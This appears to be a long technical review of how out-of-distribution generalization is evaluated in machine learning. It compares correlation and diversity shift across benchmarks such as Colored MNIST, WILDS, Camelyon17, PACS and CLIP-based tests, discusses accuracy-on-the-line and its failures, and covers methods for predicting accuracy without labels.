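*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that most image datasets cover a single kind of shift, so most suites can't test whether the two kinds need different remedies. The survey also notes that researchers report average accuracy on domain generalisation datasets, where the domains are fairly balanced, but worst-group accuracy on subpopulation shift datasets, where some groups are deliberately made rare.

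The difference in measures can itself produce a crossover. A method that raises the worst group's accuracy but lowers the average looks good when judged by worst-group accuracy and bad when judged by average accuracy, whatever the shift. Yang and colleagues found fundamental trade-offs between worst-group accuracy and other important measures.

WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications, includes examples of both shifts. Its examples of diversity shift include Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat, in which models detect wheat heads in images from different countries. CivilComments is an example of correlation shift, because mentions of gender or race are correlated with whether an online comment is labeled toxic. But these datasets have different tasks and kinds of data, so comparing a method's results across them has the same problem as comparing PACS with CelebA.

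The name given to a suite's shift can also be misleading. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) describes its subject as subpopulation shift, but it tests models on subpopulations *absent* from training. It uses ImageNet's class hierarchy to divide broad classes into finer ones, so that a model could, for example, learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. In the terms of Ye and colleagues, this is closer to diversity shift.

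The most recent large suite tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and used training-domain validation throughout. The test domains are kitchens absent from training; human, animal or cartoon actors; machines under other operating conditions; and opinion videos from another source. Other tests corrupt or remove one of the inputs. All of these tests introduce new conditions, and none of the domain splits deliberately reverses a known cue.

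Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that no method wins consistently, but their tables show somewhat larger gains on some tasks. MOOSA, the best method for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. MBCD, the best method for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, led ERM by 5 points. The best method for classifying sentiment as positive or negative led by only 1 point.

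MBCD ranked first on kitchen activities but last on motor faults, slightly below ERM. Both tasks involve new conditions, so the kind of shift can't explain the reversal. As with Waterbirds and NICO++, the task matters at least as much as the kind of shift.

### Methods said to work under both shifts

Some later papers claim to handle both shifts with one method. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) match the final layer's gradient (the slope of the loss) and Hessian (its curvature) across the training domains. They tested this under severe correlation shift and diversity shift, among other conditions, and call the results promising.

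The mathematics explains why such a method might address both shifts. Suppose the network's only feature is colour, coded as $z = 1$ or $z = -1$, with both colours equally common. The final layer multiplies it by a weight $w$, and $\sigma(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label that the colour suggests. If colour agrees with the label with probability $p$, then

$$\text{gradient} = \sigma(w) - p, \qquad \text{Hessian} = \sigma(w)\left(1 - \sigma(w)\right).$$

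With $\sigma(w) = 0.85$, the gradient is 0.05 in the environment with 80% agreement and −0.05 in the one with 90%, so matching gradients penalises the use of colour. The Hessian is 0.1275 in both, because the curvature of this loss depends on the features and predictions but not on the labels. Matching Hessians can instead penalise features whose size or spread differs between domains, such as brush strokes that occur only in paintings. Gradient matching therefore works somewhat like IRM, and Hessian matching somewhat like CORAL, which Hemati and colleagues describe as approximate Hessian alignment.

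Their theorem gives a more limited guarantee. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the final layer and consider all weights within a small distance $\delta$ of the best ones. The extra loss from using such weights can be larger in the test domain than in the training domain, but the difference is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\lVert H_{\text{test}} - H_{\text{train}} \rVert + \text{smaller terms},$$

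where $H$ is the Hessian and the double bars measure the size of the difference. This assumes that the *same* final layer is best in both domains. For a network that uses colour, the best weight satisfies $\sigma(w) = p$, so it changes with the environment and the theorem doesn't apply. The bound also contains the Hessian of the test domain, which nobody has during training. Hemati and colleagues match the training domains to each other and rely on this carrying over, as feature matching does.

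Do and colleagues claim more explicitly that POGM "efficiently tackles correlation and diversity shifts". The method trains a copy of the network on each domain and records how the weights change. It then averages these changes and adds a limited step in the direction of the mix of domain changes least aligned with that average, so that no domain is neglected.

In the main comparison by Do and colleagues, which uses test-domain validation, POGM beats ERM on all five datasets of photographs and drawings. The gains range from 1.3 points on DomainNet to 4.4 on VLCS. On Colored MNIST, POGM scores 66.3%, against 57.8% for ERM, 67.0% for VREx and 68.8% for Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients. Do and colleagues say that POGM does notably worse on this dataset.

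These figures are averages over the three environments. If a model reaches the 75% ceiling on the two easier environments, an average of 66.3% implies about 49% accuracy on the reversed one, and 57.8% implies about 23%. POGM's improvement over ERM would then only bring it up to chance on the reversed environment. With training-domain validation, POGM's average falls to between 50% and 52% in every variant tested, which is close to what a model without any protection would score.

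This is not surprising, because POGM still combines the changes from the training domains with positive weights, and colour remains the better cue in any such mix of the two usual environments. The gains on the other datasets may be real, but Do and colleagues give no ERM score to compare with POGM's results under training-domain validation. Some slips in the paper also call for caution. For example, the appendix describes Terra Incognita, a dataset of animal photographs, as satellite and aerial pictures of terrain.

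Combining methods gave a more promising result in the same paper. CIRL, which changes the images' representation during training, scored 62.1% on Colored MNIST and 86.3% on PACS by itself. With POGM, it scored 71.4% and 90.1%, higher than either method alone on both datasets. The POGM scores in that comparison match those chosen by test-domain validation, so the combination needs a test under a selection rule that a user could follow.

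## Natural test sets and large pre-trained models

Researchers deliberately built a misleading cue into Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. When test data come from another hospital, camera or year, nobody knows beforehand whether a cue's relationship to the label has changed, whether the conditions are unfamiliar, or both. Comparing many models gives some evidence, because if the models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data, what they learned in training seems to carry over.

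### Accuracy on the line

This is the usual result, according to *Accuracy on the Line*. It plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, and the points lay close to a straight line. The pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap photographs, and across architectures, settings, training set sizes and training times. It was weaker for Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.

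The line appears after a change of scale. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The accuracies are on the line if, for some number $a$ and a small $\varepsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\right| \leq \varepsilon.$$

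If $a$ is positive, a developer can improve accuracy on new data just by improving it on familiar data.

A strong spurious correlation should break this pattern. Suppose a network follows the background in a share $r$ of pictures and the animal's shape in the rest. Shape gives the right answer with probability $s$, and background with probability $c$. The network's accuracy is then

$$(1-r)\,s + r\,c = s + r\,(c - s).$$

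Relying more on the background raises accuracy if $c$ is above $s$ and lowers it if $c$ is below $s$. Suppose $s$ stays at 0.8 while $c$ falls from 0.9 in training to 0.1 at test time. Networks with $r$ equal to 0, 0.5 and 1 then score 80%, 85% and 90% on pictures like those in training, but 80%, 45% and 10% on the test pictures, so their ranking reverses.

The reversal depends on which networks we compare. If every network has $r = 0.2$ and they differ only in how well they recognise shapes, raising $s$ from 0.6 to 0.9 improves familiar accuracy from 66% to 90% and new accuracy from 50% to 74%. The accuracies rise together, even though the cue has reversed and every network scores 16 points lower on the new pictures. Models can therefore show accuracy on the line while relying on a harmful cue, provided they all rely on it to a similar extent.

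### Where the pattern breaks

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example of each of the four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues found in a large 2022 study. Each example plots models' out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. Models trained on DomainNet's clip art and tested on its sketches formed a rising line. Models trained on PACS sketches and tested on photographs formed a vertical line, because their accuracy was similar on sketches but very different on photographs. Models trained on DomainNet's infographics and tested on its quick drawings formed a low horizontal line, because none did well on the drawings. Models trained at one camera location in Terra Incognita and tested at another showed no clear trend.

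All four cases involve new styles or places, so diversity shift does not produce a single pattern. The vertical line is expected under the theory of unconstrained predictions, because equally good models can make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues suspected that this was because of how researchers chose their models, and tested this on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every starting network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

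They then trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty when layers in the same set relied on the same features. This gave a much wider range of accuracies. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose, accuracy at the new hospital rose at first and then fell. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes of ordinary training and pooled all ten starting networks in one plot, the falling trend disappeared and a vertical line remained.

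Training-domain validation similarly affects comparisons of methods, because it misses models that give up some familiar accuracy to do better elsewhere. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is not inevitable, however. Teney and colleagues note that methods with extra knowledge about the task exceed both the best familiar accuracy and the best new accuracy in their experiments.

They also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts. The task with the abstracts was to predict a paper's subject. The test abstracts came from a different period, and nobody had designed a misleading cue for them.

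An inverse pattern is evidence that some models rely on features that don't carry over, but it doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Ye and colleagues put Camelyon17 in their diversity group, with an estimated correlation shift of zero. If a network's predictions are no better than chance when it relies on an unfamiliar stain, $c$ is 0.5 in the formula above, and greater reliance still lowers accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues found that unfamiliar colours did little harm to networks that had learned a colour cue, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

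Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and nuisance features together can also be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to use something other than the core features, which can cause more errors once the nuisance features change. This failure can occur with or without a spurious cue.

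### Do the standard tests contain a harmful cue?

A benchmark may be a poor test of remedies for correlation shift if accuracy on the line holds for it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a test reveals that a model relies on spurious features. Accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. It still holds for most of the leading datasets they audited, which suggests that these datasets don't contain the kind of change that would make a spurious cue harmful.

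The cue need not reverse. According to Salaudeen, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, it is enough that the cue becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The formula for shape and background shows why. Reliance on the background helps in training and hurts at test time whenever

$$c_{\text{test}} < s < c_{\text{train}}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, a drop in $c$ from 0.9 to 0.7 reverses the ranking of the networks, even though the background is still right more often than not. If $c$ drops only to 0.85, the background still predicts the label better than shape does, so a method that makes the network ignore the background will lower test accuracy, and ERM will look robust.

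If IRM or VREx fails to beat ERM on such a dataset, that is little evidence about how well it handles a harmful cue. The dataset can still be a good test of diversity shift, as PACS was meant to be. Calling it "misspecified" is fair only when researchers use it to measure robustness to spurious correlations.

A perfect line also does not prove that the cue is harmless. In the example where every network had $r = 0.2$, the line was perfect even though the cue was harmful. An audit therefore needs models that differ in how much they rely on the cue, which Teney and colleagues tried to produce with their penalty.

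The few well-specified datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues list suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Such events can quickly change which features correlate with an outcome, without anyone editing the data.

### Averages that hide failing subsets

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

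1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains.
2. Record each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data, and whether it classifies each test example correctly.
3. Give every test example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset at a chosen size.
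4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The shares follow from the counts.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest inverse subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
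| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, where the task was to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images, which is three-quarters of the set. The two trends can be opposite because correlation doesn't depend on the size of a change. Suppose a better model scores 70% instead of 72% on the subset and 90% instead of 60% on the remaining images. Its overall accuracy is then 75% instead of about 69%. Better models do consistently worse on the images in the subset, but the drop on each image could be small.

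Some of this could come from searching for bad examples, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The inverse pattern remained, though with a different strength, when they selected examples using one family of architectures and tested another family on them. For the chest X-rays, images without an abnormality made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set, so the subset isn't just one of the two classes.

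Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a picture of a dog is labeled "horse", a better model will disagree with the label more often than a poor one. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples and conclude that their method doesn't confuse spurious cues with general difficulty, such as uniform label noise. But when almost every model gets an image wrong, the results vary too little between models to show much correlation in either direction. Wrong labels could plausibly explain 6% of the PACS sketches, but are less likely to explain 77% of the X-rays, unless the hospitals had different standards for calling an image normal.

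The evidence is mixed on whether these subsets reflect correlation shift or diversity shift. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead chose the test images farthest from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a large image-and-text model, the correlation was often positive, so unfamiliarity alone is evidently not enough to make better models fail. In Terra Incognita, however, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out showed centred bobcats in daylight, like the training data. A network that relies on daylight could fail on the infrared pictures because the daylight cue is missing, because infrared pictures are unfamiliar, or both.

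The small subset in PACS fits the view that a change of style is mostly diversity shift. The subsets in Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita fit less well, because Ye and colleagues estimated zero correlation shift for both. Their estimator may have missed cues that matter only in part of the data.

One objection is that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps prediction across the whole test set. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a link between occupation and gender can hold in both training and test data and still harm the people who don't fit it. The disagreement is partly about whether to aim for average accuracy. That is a reasonable goal if successes on one group can make up for errors on another, but this trade-off is rarely acceptable in medical diagnosis.

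### Tables of records

Outside images, changes in the relation between inputs and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, seem to be the more common problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ were the most prevalent. They warn that earlier findings about which algorithms work, which came mostly from covariate shifts, may not hold when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes.

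One likely reason is that a table usually omits more of what determines the label than a photograph does. A row of census data, for example, omits much of what affects a person's income or employment. If an omitted factor differs between two states, the correct prediction for the same row differs too, as when Cai and colleagues withheld education from a model.

An input affected by this kind of change, such as age, may be a legitimate predictor whose meaning depends on the missing factor, rather than a misleading cue that the model should have ignored. Removing that input could lower accuracy everywhere, while collecting the missing factor could help in both places. Penalties such as IRM's can't supply information that the table doesn't contain.

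### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital with unlabelled images can't measure a model's accuracy on them, but it can try to estimate that accuracy from the model's outputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of doing this on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Each method was scored by the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

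Two of the methods show why the kind of shift should matter. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) picks a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. It then uses the share of test examples above the same threshold as its estimate of test accuracy. The agreement method relies on the observation that models that agree more often on new data also tend to be more accurate on it.

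If an unfamiliar pencil sketch makes models less confident and more likely to disagree, both methods will correctly predict lower accuracy. But models that have learned the background cue can all confidently label a cow on a beach "dog", and both methods will then count the error as a correct prediction. Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for CelebA, where models confidently misclassify blond men because they have learned to associate blond hair with women.

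The last column below, calculated from the published scores, is the mean over five methods that don't need a variety of labels in the test set.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Mean of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
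| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Worst group only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.50 |

Prediction works well for new styles and badly for the three datasets with a known spurious correlation. Part of this contrast comes from the test sets for those three datasets, which each contain only the worst group and therefore only one label. One of the ten methods, confidence optimal transport, compares the labels a model predicts on the test set with the true labels in the validation set. On CelebA, where the test set contains only blond men, a perfect model predicts "blond" every time. Those predictions differ greatly from the validation labels, so the method gives the model a poor score. The method's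 rank correlation on CelebA was −0.92.

Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by testing the five other methods on one PACS class at a time. The average rank correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, so having a single label doesn't explain why those methods failed on the three datasets. The check used different images and models, but it still supports the idea that spurious correlations are to blame.

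Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 don't fit neatly into this division. Ye and colleagues put them in the diversity group, but accuracy on them was at least as hard to predict as on Waterbirds and CelebA. Salaudeen and colleagues also found sizeable inverse subsets in both, but only a small one in PACS. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but both studies suggest that a change of camera or hospital often involves misleading cues as well as new conditions, while a change of drawing style mostly involves only new conditions.

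The success on NICO++ also needs explaining, because the dataset's backgrounds differ widely. Yu and colleagues point to the low concept shift that Zhang and colleagues estimated for it. But that estimate rises when models fail to transfer, so a low value may mean only that models transfer well on NICO++, which is nearly the same as the success it is supposed to explain.

ImageNet-V2 is at the opposite extreme from Camelyon17. ATC and agreement both reached 0.99 or higher, and Teney and colleagues use the dataset as their example of a mild shift with a positive correlation. This makes it harder to believe the large correlation shift that Ye and colleagues estimated for it.

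### When pre-training has already covered the test domain

Pre-training can invalidate a test on new conditions, because the model may already have seen them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the test domain is supposed to be unseen, but that the usual definition of the problem doesn't mention pre-trained weights. If a network is pre-trained on the photographs in ImageNet and then trained on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, testing it on photographs doesn't measure how well it handles an unfamiliar style.

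The problem is greater for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match images from the web with their captions. The web contains plenty of sketches, cartoons and product pictures, so a high score on PACS or OfficeHome could mean that CLIP generalises to new styles, or that it has already learned these styles.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two possibilities in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They divided the test images in DomainBed by how well the pre-trained model matched each image with the text of its correct label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. Having similar images in the pre-training data mattered less than how well the model had learned them.

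This is good evidence that recent gains on DomainBed owe a lot to pre-training. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar styles, because a blurred photograph or a wrong label can also cause a poor match and put an image in the difficult part. Selecting images on which a model does badly also guarantees some drop in accuracy for methods that start from the same model.

Vision-language models also appear not to follow the inverse pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without training them further on the datasets. Accuracy on the failing subsets rose with accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations of 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.94 on the chest X-rays. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models may already have trained on the public copy of a dataset or on none of it, and in either case the division into familiar and new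 data no longer applies.

### Cues that come from pre-training

A large dataset has correlations of its own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that earlier tests made CLIP look robust because researchers had built them around the mistakes of ImageNet models. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, groups photographs of each animal by background. It pairs a background on which a CLIP model does well with one on which it does much worse, such as snow and grass for polar bears.

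Other CLIP models, with different architectures and pre-training data, had similar trouble with the harder backgrounds, while ImageNet models were much less affected. This suggests that CLIP models learn shared background cues from the web. The result doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds. A dataset built around the errors of an ImageNet model could reverse the comparison, as they complain about the earlier tests.

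For models that can answer questions about images, the evidence is more recent but doesn't separate the two shifts. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* (unrelated to Ye and colleagues' OoD-Bench) from about 40,000 pairs of an image and an object category, taken from everyday photographs and street scenes. They looked for two kinds of difficult case: objects that have little to do with the main scene, and objects in an unusual form. The first can involve a misleading context, as in correlation shift, and the second resembles diversity shift.

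To find these cases automatically, they used CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. An image-name pair counted as hard if both models gave the correct name a low score or ranked another name above it. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each image contained the object, and then asked the same question in negative form.

Most models were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard pairs than on ordinary ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the best closed model tested, and its accuracy was 26% lower. The errors were often missed objects, and LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, also from 2024, failed to recognise more than half of the hard ones. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the hard pairs rose by about 10% for Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so these scores don't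 apply to current systems.

The drop could have causes other than a shift. A small or half-hidden object is hard to see even if the training data contain thousands like it, and CLIP and BLIP-2 would probably give it a low score too. Lin and colleagues argue that their examples are outside the training distribution, and estimate that the overlap with the training data of open models is negligible. They can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they use the drop in accuracy as evidence. But one would expect accuracy to drop on difficult data as well as on unfamiliar data.

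### Shortcuts in language tasks

Language models face a similar problem in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence is often labelled as following from another when the two share many words, so counting shared words is a useful shortcut. A test called HANS uses pairs for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues with BERT, a language model from 2018. Copies trained with different random seeds were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely.

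This complicates the idea that training runs share the same mistakes under correlation shift. The copies evidently relied on the shortcut to different degrees. The training data may have contained too few exceptions to determine how much each copy should rely on it, just as photographs don't determine how a network should treat pencil strokes.

Teney and colleagues also reexamined results from a study of several language benchmarks. They found an inverse pattern on three language inference tests, where the shifts were severe, and a positive one in question answering, where the shifts were milder. Because both the task and the severity varied, we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

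*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) directly compares question-answering models' scores on unfamiliar datasets with the same models' reliance on known shortcuts. If the correct answer usually appears near words from the question in both the training data and the new dataset, a model that relies on this shortcut will do well on both. A high score on the new dataset then shows that the model can handle its subject or style, but not that the model understands the question.

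### What more data can change

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen criticizing the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. Adding more pictures from the same sources does not weaken a background cue, so whether scale helps depends on what the additional data contain. Teney and colleagues make this argument about inverse correlations in general, and cite a study that traced CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity.

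More varied data can reduce diversity shift more directly, because a style is no longer new once the training set includes it. But coverage remains uneven. If a web-scale dataset has a million photographs of cows and a few hundred sketches, sketches are within the training support, but testing on them is now a case of subpopulation shift. If most of those sketches also come from children's books in which cows wear bells, a network can learn to recognise the bell. The larger dataset has then replaced some of the diversity shift with a correlation that may not hold in other sketches.

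Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models and higher-quality pre-training data reduced the effect of the background cues in CounterAnimal. The benefit of better data fits the argument about distributions, since careful data selection changes which animals appear against which backgrounds. That argument doesn't account for the benefit of larger models, but a larger network may recognise the animal more reliably and so gain less from using the background.
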